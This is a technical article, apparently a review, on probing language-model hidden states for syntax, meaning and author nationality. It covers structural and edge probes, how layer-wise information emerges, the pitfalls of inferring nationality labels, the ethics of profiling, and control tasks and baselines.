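| **the** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **chef** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **who** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **fell** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **laughed** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In a real model the distances are only approximate, so few pairs of words are exactly 1 apart. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the usual way to build a tree from them, Prim's algorithm. It starts from any word and repeatedly adds the unconnected word closest to any word already in the tree. Starting from "chef", it would add "the", "fell" and "laughed" at distance 1 each, and then "who" through "fell".

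The distances have to be squared because trees branch. "The", "fell" and "laughed" are each 1 link from "chef" and 2 links from one another. With ordinary distances, two points that are 1 away from "chef" and 2 away from each other must lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. With squared distances, the three links can leave "chef" at right angles, so the squared distance between each pair of words is 1 + 1 = 2 by Pythagoras' theorem.

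Nobody knows the right B for a real model in advance. Hewitt and Manning learned it from sentences that people had parsed by hand, by making this sum as small as possible:

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here s runs over the sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d(i, j) is the true distance between words i and j in the sentence's tree. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

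Distances alone do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second map, under which the squared length of a word's vector matches its depth in the tree. In the worked example, the same B happens to work for depth too, giving squared lengths of 0 for "laughed", 1 for "chef", 2 for "the" and "fell", and 3 for "who". Neither measure gives the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) raises this limitation, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies an extension called the polar probe, which also predicts the type and direction of each link.

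The standard score is the share of links the probe recovers, ignoring direction. Oliver's Notes, a personal website, lists Hewitt and Manning's results as 79.8% for layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large. The probe did not find such trees in baseline representations, including word vectors that ignore context, so the trees cannot come from the probe's training alone. In a few of Hewitt's example sentences, the probe attaches "the" to a verb, which no parser would do, but still links the subject to its verb across several intervening nouns.

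In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models and found that how well probes recovered syntactic features from a model did not predict its performance on targeted tests of English syntax.

Tests of a model's syntax often use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature of interest. For example, a model passes if it gives "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself". In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. On BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for quantifiers and several other phenomena that involve meaning. The review also checked 147 probing studies, and 85% of them recovered the syntax they tested for, with little difference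 between phenomena. That rate may be this high partly because some failures were never published.

### Meaning and edge probing

Many questions about meaning, such as who did the pushing in "Mary pushed John", concern the relation between two parts of a sentence. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) put such questions into one format, called edge probing. The researcher marks one or two spans of words, and the probe predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two.

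Suppose the marked spans are "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". The probe pools the hidden states within each span, joins the two vectors and passes them to a small neural network, which should label the ice cream as the thing eaten. The probe has no access to hidden states outside the spans, so it can use information from the rest of the sentence only if the model's attention has already carried that information into them. Edge probes are nonlinear, so they can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

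Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared hidden states from BERT-large with a baseline that used only the model's word embeddings. The scores are F1, which falls with both missed labels and false ones:

| Task | Example | Embeddings only | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" is the subject of "is fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity type | "Disney" is an organization | 91.8 | 96.5 |
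| Semantic roles | "Mary" is the one who pushes | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "it" refers to "Disney" | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Hard coreference | "they" refers to "characters", not "audiences" | 53.0 | 61.4 |

Entity type had one of the highest scores but one of the smallest gains, since a name such as "Disney" is usually enough to identify the type. Semantic roles gained 16 points overall. Core roles such as the doer, which follow closely from syntax, gained 18, while roles such as purpose or cause gained 10. The score on the hard coreference cases, which grammar alone cannot settle, was 61.4, plus or minus about 6 points. BERT's hidden states clearly made sentence structure easier to recover, but there was less evidence that they captured meaning beyond structure.

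### Whether syntax comes before meaning

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the same tasks to find where in the network each kind of information appears. They found that BERT follows the same order as older language software, which tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out roles and references.

They trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1 together, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

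Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

and the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, is the expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If a probe scores 80 with layer 0 alone, then 88, 90, 90 and 92 as layers 1 to 4 are added one at a time, the gains are 8, 2, 0 and 2. The expected layer is (1×8 + 2×2 + 3×0 + 4×2) / 12, or about 1.7. Examples that the probe already gets right at layer 0 do not count toward this average.

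Moving up through the layers, probes recovered parts of speech first, then constituents (phrases), dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Entity types were harder to place in this order because layer 1 was enough for many examples, while predictions for others kept improving into the high layers. Syntax tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

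This order holds on average, but in individual sentences probes can identify a word's role before its final entity type. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probes recovered that Toronto was the thing being "smoked", the label changed to organization, meaning the sports team.

The depth at which a property appears also depends on the measure. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but when a probe could weight all 24 layers at once, it put most of the weight on layers 9 to 20. Both measures gave the same general order of tasks, but they would place syntax in quite different layers.

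Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". They built a probe that also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and they report that this revealed stronger regularities than layer depth did.

All of this work concerned BERT, and BERT and its variants still account for 58% of the results Graichen and colleagues reviewed. Current models are decoders and much larger. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original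 sentence with a paraphrase.

The similarity score is based on whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have partners that are close neighbours in the other. A score of 1 means the nearest neighbours always correspond, and 0 means the two sets are unrelated. Sentences with matching syntax scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Meaning therefore emerges later than syntax, but syntax is still encoded in the layers where meaning appears.

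Acevedo and colleagues got these scores by keeping the last few tokens in order. When they averaged the tokens instead, similarity fell for syntax and rose for meaning, because averaging discards word order. Jackson and colleagues also used averages when they trained their nationality probe on whole texts, so the probe may have missed patterns that depend on word order.

Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove each kind of information. They averaged the vectors of sentences that share a syntactic template, which gives a direction for that template, and took this component out of the sentence being tested. For meaning, they did the same with the average of a sentence's translations into six languages. They measured the effects with two probes, one that identifies the template and one that looks for the correct paraphrase among a sentence's three closest matches:

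| Component removed | Template accuracy | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This separation is about as clean as any that probing has produced, but it isn't total, because removing syntax did make paraphrases less similar on the neighbour-based measure. The sentences also had at most ten words, and a matching part-of-speech sequence is an easy form of syntax. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, so high similarity in the first layers of DeepSeek-V3 does not mean that those layers have parsed the sentences.

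*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) is a harder test of syntax, comparing types of clause in 13 decoders from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The contrast between finite clauses (as in "that she left") and bare ones (as in "her leave") had a significant effect in the predicted direction at 94% of layers in the median model and 63% in the lowest, the smallest Gemma. This too suggests that syntactic information is present in most of a decoder's layers. A subtler contrast, between bare clauses and clauses with "to", had weaker and more localised effects.

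Other recent work supports the older picture. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) trains no probe and looks only at the geometry of hidden states in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. In early layers, the tokens that repel others are overwhelmingly function words, such as "the" and "of", and this pattern fades with depth. The paper takes this as a sign that syntax comes early and meaning late. But distinguishing function words from content words is only a small part of syntax, and the evidence for meaning in the late layers is only suggestive.

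Graichen and colleagues found that, among 56 probing studies that reported a location, the middle layers were most often best for syntax. The studies mostly described syntax as stronger there but did not claim it was absent from other layers. Together, the results suggest that meaning loosely tends to become accessible in later layers than word form and syntax, with a great deal of overlap. The layer where a probe performs best is therefore weak evidence of what kind of information it uses. A nationality probe that performed best in the middle layers could be relying on syntax, meaning or both.

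### Written rules and minimal pairs

The labels for all these targets follow written guidelines, which annotators can consult when they disagree. Universal Dependencies defines what counts as a subject or a past form, and OntoNotes, which supplied most of the edge-probing labels, defines semantic roles and coreference. Each label also belongs to a particular word, span or sentence, so researchers know which hidden states to probe.

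Such schemes are still conventions, and a probe can only show that a model's hidden states agree with the chosen one. In an example from Acevedo and colleagues, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "I liked the twist in the plot". The two sentences therefore match under their labels, but a parser should give them different structures, because "with a spoon" modifies "ate" and "in the plot" modifies "the twist".

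Researchers can also check labels that follow rules for errors. Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser to label their sentences, so one of them, a linguist, checked 200 test sentences from each task that relied on the parser. The parser was right on 84 to 88% of them, depending on the task. A probe that scored 95% on one of those tasks would have to reproduce some of the parser's mistakes.

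Minimal pairs can isolate the label. The two sentences share their topic, length and all but one of their words, so a probe cannot use topic or length to tell them apart. He and colleagues (2024), whose work Li and Subramani summarise, probed GPT-2 with such pairs and found that it captured syntax in the first third of its layers and that morphology was harder to decode.

When exact pairs do not exist, researchers can look for near ones. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) tests whether probes can identify the noun-to-noun construction, as in "day to day". The probes distinguished real cases from lookalikes with the same word pattern. They also rejected versions with the words in the wrong order, and did this best at layer 9.

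Even in grammar, minimal pairs cover only phenomena that a small edit can express, and if the same words always mark the same class, a probe can identify the class from those words alone. For that reason, Conneau and colleagues used different target words in the training and test sentences. A researcher can make a minimal pair of persona prompts by changing "British" to "Chinese", but the two introductions that the model then writes may differ in almost every sentence.

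## How a nationality label differs from a grammatical one

A researcher who changes "British" to "Chinese" in a persona prompt has two labels but still has to decide whom they describe. "Chinese" could describe the person who wrote a text, the person who typed a prompt, the character the model is playing, or someone the text mentions. Each is a separate target for a probe, though all of them could naturally be called "nationality".

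### Whose nationality

| Target | Sample sentence | Whose nationality the probe should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Author | "We propose new method for parsing of long sentence." | The Chinese researcher who wrote it |
| User | "My A-levels start in May, so can you plan my revision?" | The British student who typed it |
| Persona | "Write the introduction as a Chinese postdoctoral researcher." | The character the model is to play |
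| Person mentioned | "Tu Youyou shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 2015." | Tu Youyou, who is Chinese |

One conversation can involve people of several nationalities. A Brazilian student might paste in an abstract by a Japanese colleague and ask the model to rewrite it as a British professor would, keeping a reference to a Chinese chemist. The hidden states could encode all four nationalities, and the training labels determine which of them a probe learns to detect.

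The hidden states to save also depend on whose nationality the probe is meant to predict. For a person mentioned in the text, the obvious choice is the hidden states at the tokens of the name. For a user, it is those at the user's messages or at the last token before the model replies. A probe for the model's persona can use the tokens the model generates, and a probe for a text's author usually pools hidden states across the whole text. If the model wrote the text, there is no human author whose nationality a probe could recover.

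A probe trained for one target can easily end up detecting another. *Dataset Geography* (2021) points out that a classifier for an author's native language will probably label a text Finnish if it mentions Finland, because Finns mention Finland often. That works for many texts, but the classifier is detecting the topic. Likewise, if a model brings up China more often when it writes as a Chinese researcher, a probe could separate the personas by topic alone.

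### Nationality and the attributes that go with it

Some governments analyse recordings of asylum seekers' speech to check where they come from. The Language and National Origin Group, an international group of linguists, responded to this practice with *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), which describes national origin, nationality and citizenship as "political or bureaucratic characteristics, which have no necessary connection to language". Speech can sometimes show where a person was socialised, meaning where they learned to be a member of a local society. That is often the country of their nationality, but taking a new citizenship does not in itself change how a person writes.

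Nationality can come apart from each of the attributes that people commonly use to guess it:

| Attribute | Same nationality, different attribute | Different nationality, same attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | Indians who grew up with Hindi or with Telugu | Britons and Australians who grew up with English |
| Language variety | Americans who speak African American English and Americans who don't | Speakers of the same Dari dialect from Afghanistan and Pakistan |
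| Ethnicity | Black and white Americans | Hazaras from Afghanistan and from Pakistan |
| Residence | Britons in Leeds and in Singapore | British and Chinese colleagues in one Leeds laboratory |
| Culture | Britons from different religious traditions | Families on both sides of a border who keep the same festivals |

The Hazara case is one of the examples in the guidelines. When the same variety is spoken on both sides of a border, the guidelines advise analysts to be ready to conclude that the question cannot be answered from language. More training data wouldn't help a probe in that situation.

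A British and a Chinese persona probably differ in every attribute in the table, so a probe that distinguishes them could be detecting any of these attributes. To find out which, a researcher can add personas that break the usual pattern, such as a British citizen whose first language is Mandarin or a Chinese citizen who grew up in Manchester. Culture and language are especially hard to separate in text, though some researchers have looked for neurons that respond to one and not the other.

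### A part of speech, a semantic role and a nationality

| | Part of speech | Semantic role | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit labelled | One word | A phrase and its verb | A person, usually through a whole text |
| Source of the label | Annotators with written guidelines | Annotators with written guidelines | Self-report, a guess from a name, or the prompt |
| Does the text determine it? | Nearly always | Usually | Only if the text states it |
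| Surface forms that carry it | Few: the word, its ending and its neighbours | More: word order, prepositions, the choice of verb | No fixed list: spelling, vocabulary, grammar, topic, place names |
| Minimal pair | "They run" and "their run" | "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary" | Possible for prompts, rarely for the texts people write |
| Best possible score | Close to 100%, limited by annotation errors | High, limited by ambiguous sentences | 100% for a persona named in the context; otherwise it depends on the dataset |

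The last row matters most for interpreting a score. "The results were inconclusive" could come from any English-speaking country, and no classifier can recover information that isn't there. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) calculates how much such sentences lower the best possible accuracy. If a sentence is valid in n dialects and the dataset lists only one of them as correct, even an ideal classifier has to guess, and it will be right 1/n of the time. This gives

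best expected accuracy = p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + …

where pₙ is the share of sentences valid in exactly n dialects. If 40% of the sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the ceiling is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80%. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) applied the formula to 978 sentences with regional labels and got 63.06%. A probe that scored 63% on those sentences would look poor while doing about as well as possible.

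The formula assumes that the listed label is a random pick from the valid ones. If most of the ambiguous sentences came from Egyptian sources, a classifier could beat the ceiling by guessing Egyptian for all of them. Longer texts have a higher ceiling than single sentences because they give each author more chances to use a distinctive word.

Other languages have the same problem. *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (2024) describes a dataset of sentences from newspapers in Argentina and Spain, on which human annotators averaged 54.90%, barely better than chance. Its creators later collected new annotations with a third option, "both or neither". For American versus British English, the best system in a 2014 competition reached 63.94%, according to *The WiLI benchmark dataset for written language identification* (2018). In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for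 Varieties of English* (2024), two native speakers, one of Indian English and one of British English, often disagreed when sorting reviews into Australian, Indian, British and "Cannot say".

### How much plain text reveals

Ordinary prose can still contain a lot of information about its author. The best evidence comes from native-language identification, the task of predicting a writer's first language from their writing in a second one. The standard data are essays that native speakers of 11 languages wrote for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017) compares entries from 17 teams, who had 11,000 essays for training and 1,100 for testing. The essays averaged 316 words.

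Random guessing identifies the writer's native language for 9.1% of the essays. A linear classifier that counted only single words got 71.1%, and one that used sequences of up to nine characters got 87.6%. The more elaborate winning system got 88.2%. Any probe for native language therefore has a strong text-only baseline to beat.

Language models can also do the task without training examples. Zhang and Salle (2023) report in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 reached 91.7% accuracy on an earlier test set from the same exam. Accuracy rose with text length up to about 1,250 characters, roughly the length of a 200-word research introduction. With fewer than 100 characters, the model often gave no answer.

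People are much worse than automatic systems at identifying a writer's native language. In *Oracle and Human Baselines for Native Language Identification*, Malmasi, Tetreault and Dras (2015) had ten professors and researchers with experience of non-native writing read 30 essays and choose each writer's native language from five options. The participants averaged 37.3%, where chance is 20%, and the best got 53.3%. An automatic system got 73.3%, even though most systems had misclassified half of the essays, so human accuracy doesn't show how high a score is possible.

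The same paper estimates the ceiling by counting an essay as solvable if any of 115 competition entries got it right, which gives 99.5%. That figure means little, because if 115 entries guessed independently at random among 11 languages, at least one would be right on nearly every essay. A stricter version, which requires the right language to be among the two with the most votes, gives 92.5%.

Some of the clues in these essays are grammatical. Chinese has no articles, and one Chinese speaker wrote that knowledge "could serve as path for people". Spanish uses "con" where English has both "to" and "with", which may explain the phrase "related with reality". Other clues, such as place names, have nothing to do with grammar. *Native Language Identification on Text and Speech* (2017) lists "China", "Taipei" and "Istanbul" among the character sequences that helped its classifier most, even though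 all 11 groups answered the same set of essay questions.

When identifying writers' native languages from their English, GPT-4 most often confused Hindi and Telugu, two unrelated languages of India. Zhang and Salle repeat an earlier suggestion that the cause is the English taught in India. If so, part of the signal in this task comes from the country where someone learned English, which is closer to nationality than to native language.

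Learner essays contain mistakes that professional writing mostly lacks. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested abstracts of papers in computational linguistics from eight groups, including Chinese, British and American authors. They trained classifiers on 1,600 abstracts posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1999 and 2021, then tested them on 400 abstracts from each of three periods. Chance was 12.5%:

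| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8% | 59.0% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came before ChatGPT. Accuracy was significantly lower in 2016–2022 than in the first period, but the further drop after 2022 was not significant. Utami and Sasano attribute the early decline to machine translation, which improved sharply in 2016. Changes in what computational linguists write about may also have contributed. For British authors, Gemma's F1 score fell from 0.565 to 0.235, and it mostly misclassified their abstracts as American. Chinese and French did not follow the general decline.

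The features that mark an abstract as British may change within ten years, whereas a noun remains a noun. A nationality probe that works on texts from one period may therefore fail on later ones. If the British texts in a dataset are older than the Chinese ones, a probe could also tell them apart by date instead of nationality.

### Where the labels come from

Self-report is the most direct source of such labels. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) probed for the gender and age of product reviewers, using what the reviewers had stated about themselves. But the questions people answer may not cover the attribute being studied. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used the PRISM conversations, whose participants reported their regions of birth and residence. Neither establishes nationality, since someone born in Asia who lives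 in Europe may hold a passport from either place, or from both.

When authors haven't reported their own background, researchers often infer it from their names. *Examining Scientific Writing Styles from the Perspective of Linguistic Complexity* (2018) describes a typical chain, in which surname and location are used to predict ethnicity, which is then used to predict native language. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right for only 81% of authors.

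Population records can show how strongly a name is associated with a group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) took names from North Carolina's voter registration file and kept a name only if at least 90% of the people with it belonged to the group in question. This can work for ethnicity, but only US citizens can register to vote there, so even the voters whose names suggest Chinese ancestry are Americans. Matching names to such a file therefore cannot identify a Chinese national.

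Utami and Sasano inferred language labels from authors' names and institutions. They asked a language model for the two most likely countries of origin for each author's name, and kept the author only if one of the two matched the country of the author's institution. The first, second and last authors all had to have the same country, and the researchers used that country's main official language as the label. They checked the test set by hand and found almost all the labels correct. They still call the labels estimates, because the method would fail for someone with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States and now works in China.

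The filter also removes a Chinese researcher who works in Leeds. It leaves the most typical members of each group, whose writing is probably easier to classify, so the accuracies may not hold for researchers who have moved abroad.

Another shortcut is to label a text by where it was published. *FreCDo* (2022), a large collection of French-language news from several countries, does this without checking the journalists' nationality. That is reasonable for studying regional French, but it would label a Belgian reporter at a Paris newspaper as French.

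Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect probe. With two classes, and errors unrelated to anything the probe detects,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the probe's accuracy against the true labels and e is the share of labels that are wrong. A probe with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86% if a tenth of the labels were wrong. If the errors follow a pattern, the probe can learn the pattern and score higher than it should. For instance, a probe trained on labels derived from names may learn to recognise names.

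In a persona prompt, the researcher assigns the nationality, so the label always matches the instruction, but the prose might not reflect that nationality at all. If a model wrote the same introduction for a British and a Chinese persona, the two copies would still have different labels. A probe that scored 100% on their hidden states would be detecting the instruction.

### Different cues for the same group

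A prompt can signal a nationality in many ways. The user might say "I'm British", be named Nigel, write "colour" or ask about A-levels. Researchers usually choose one cue and treat it as representing the group. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the choice of cue matters, using race, gender and age rather than nationality.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 for *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The demographic cues were a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation, or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male".

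For each prompt, the shift is the model's answer with a cue minus its answer without one. Shifts for the same racial group under different types of cue correlated at about 0.66 on average. Shifts for Black and white users under the same type of cue correlated at about 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group did.

Correlation does not detect a constant difference between groups. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between the groups would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes, and these were no more consistent. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task they tested, one cue indicated an advantage for Black users while another indicated a disadvantage.

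They also asked the models to guess the user's race. This is how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | About 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

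OLMo2 never predicted "Black" from dialect, but dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of either other model. A cue's wording alone can apparently change the output. African American English also lowered the prompts' reading level, while earlier conversations raised it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues on seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the cues. This seems to contradict Tonneau and colleagues' result because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in the answers. Most of the variation in raw answers comes from the questions, since a model will recommend more pay for a surgeon than for a cashier regardless of what information it has about the user.

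When Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between groups, the results again depended on the cue. Of the 24 combinations of task and attribute, explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20, names in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) in only one, and real earlier conversations in nine. Another cue produced the same set of differences as the real conversations in only two of those nine.

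Both papers studied outputs, so their implications for probes are inferred. Suppose an explicit statement of nationality adds a vector a to the hidden state, while a subtler cue such as spelling adds b. These shift the score of a probe with weights w by w · a and w · b, respectively. Training on explicit statements makes w · a large but does not constrain w · b. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 0) will classify explicit statements perfectly, but spelling will not change its score.

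Hidden states might still contain a shared direction for nationality that does not show in the models' answers. Researchers can look for it by training a probe on several cues, testing it on an unseen cue, and reporting the score for each cue separately. A probe trained on a single cue supports a claim about that cue only. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend checking what else each cue changes, such as length or reading level, because a probe can learn those differences too.

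### Categories, consent and profiling

A probe with two classes, British and Chinese, assigns every text to one of them, even a text by a Brazilian. It may have learned a broader distinction, such as native versus non-native English. An easy check is to run it on Australian and Japanese texts. If it labels nearly all the Australian texts British and nearly all the Japanese texts Chinese, nationality is the wrong name for what it detects.

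Dropping difficult cases makes categories look more distinct than they are. Lauscher and colleagues, following the creators of their review data, excluded everyone aged 35 to 45 so that "young" and "old" would not overlap. A nationality study that did the same would exclude dual nationals and recent immigrants, and its score would not apply to them. Names pose a similar problem for gender. Weeber and colleagues could not find names that identify non-binary people, so they used names common to men and women and called the group "unisex".

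Consent affects the choice of label source. Someone who publishes an abstract has not agreed to have their presumed native language or nationality recorded in a dataset. Self-reports collected for research are better on consent if participants can decline to answer and the researcher excludes those who do. Synthetic personas don't require consent, but they provide no evidence about how real British or Chinese people write.

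Under the asylum guidelines, linguists should never express their certainty as a percentage and should always combine linguistic evidence with other kinds. A logistic-regression probe outputs such a percentage, and using it to judge real applicants could lead to many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 applicants say they come from one country, 20 of them actually come from its neighbour, and a probe is right about 95% of people in each group. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 people who told the truth, so 72% of those flagged would be truthful. Researchers who probe real people's texts can reduce this risk by including a "cannot say" option, publishing results only for groups, and keeping the trained probe and individual scores private.

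## Baselines and controls that give a probe score its meaning

A probe that identifies nationality in 90% of held-out texts may be detecting something the model inferred about the writer. It may also be recognising authors from its training set, or British spellings that word counts alone would reveal. Researchers can rule out these alternative explanations one at a time.

### Chance and the most common label

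Random guessing among K equally common labels is right 1/K of the time. When some labels are more common than others, always choosing the most common one does better. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts in a collection Lauscher and colleagues sampled from, so a probe with 80% accuracy on the full collection would barely beat answering "man" every time. A researcher can correct for this by balancing the labels or reporting F1 averaged over them. Always answering "man" gives an F1 of 0.88 for men and 0 for women, an average of 0.44.

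Balancing nationality labels over the whole dataset isn't always enough. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of medical and law abstracts, and Chinese authors wrote 90% of the medical ones while British authors wrote 90% of the law ones. Each nationality has half the texts, but a probe that detects only the field will be right 90% of the time. The fair baseline here is to predict the most common label within each field. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind for hidden states at different positions in a sequence.

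### Control tasks

A score above chance may come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They built the control task as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 labels at random.
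2. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test sentences.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and score it on the test sentences.

If "run" draws the label for adjectives, it counts as an adjective everywhere. No rule of grammar predicts this, so the probe can succeed only by recognising "run" in the hidden state and remembering its label. For words that never appeared in training, it has to guess. The comparison gives

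selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control, so its slight lead could easily come from memorisation. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Limiting it to rank 10, so that it first compresses each hidden state to ten numbers, made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy.

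Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there. They also probed an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings, which reached 96.3%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on anything ELMo had learned about context.

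A nationality label belongs to a whole text, so the control task needs a different repeated unit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the task by giving one fixed random label to all hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. For texts by real people, the natural unit is the author. Suppose 40 authors wrote five texts each, and the researcher trains on four texts per author and tests on the fifth. For the control, the researcher labels each author "British" or "Chinese" by coin toss. If the probe gets 85% on these labels, it can recognise authors, and a score of 90% on their true nationalities means little. With so few authors, the coin tosses may match many true nationalities, so the researcher should average the control score over many draws.

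For generated texts, the unit could be the prompt template, though recognising a template would not reveal the nationality if every template appears equally often with both nationalities.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a score on random labels depends only on the probe. Its prompt-based probing method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection is fair, because hidden states that make words easy to recognise also make the control task easy. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states.

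### Why shuffling the labels is a weaker check

Many researchers instead shuffle the labels text by text and train the probe again. This leaves nothing consistent to memorise. Suppose half the shuffled test labels are "Chinese", and the probe answers "Chinese" for a share q of the test texts. Its expected accuracy is

q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

The result is one half for any q, so it does not depend on the probe or the hidden states. A neural network with a million weights would get the same result as a linear probe. In *Refit the Probe*, control probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task with a baseline of 0.500, while the real probes scored almost 1.

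Jackson and colleagues subtract the probe's accuracy on shuffled labels from its accuracy on the real labels and call the difference selectivity, citing Hewitt and Liang. With balanced labels, this difference is roughly the accuracy minus one half, so it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

Shuffling is still useful for finding mistakes. If a researcher repeats the whole procedure on shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, and the average comes out at 60%, the test data has probably influenced that choice. Shuffles also give a p-value:

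p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p-value shows that the labels are related to the hidden states, but the relation could come from spelling or topic.

A stricter control shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. Shuffling labels within each position preserves that pattern, so the control probe can use it too. The probes trained on real labels still did better in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUC of 0.28 in the Llama model tested and 0.26 in the Qwen model. In a nationality study, shuffling labels within each topic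 would show how much the probe detects beyond topic.

### Description length

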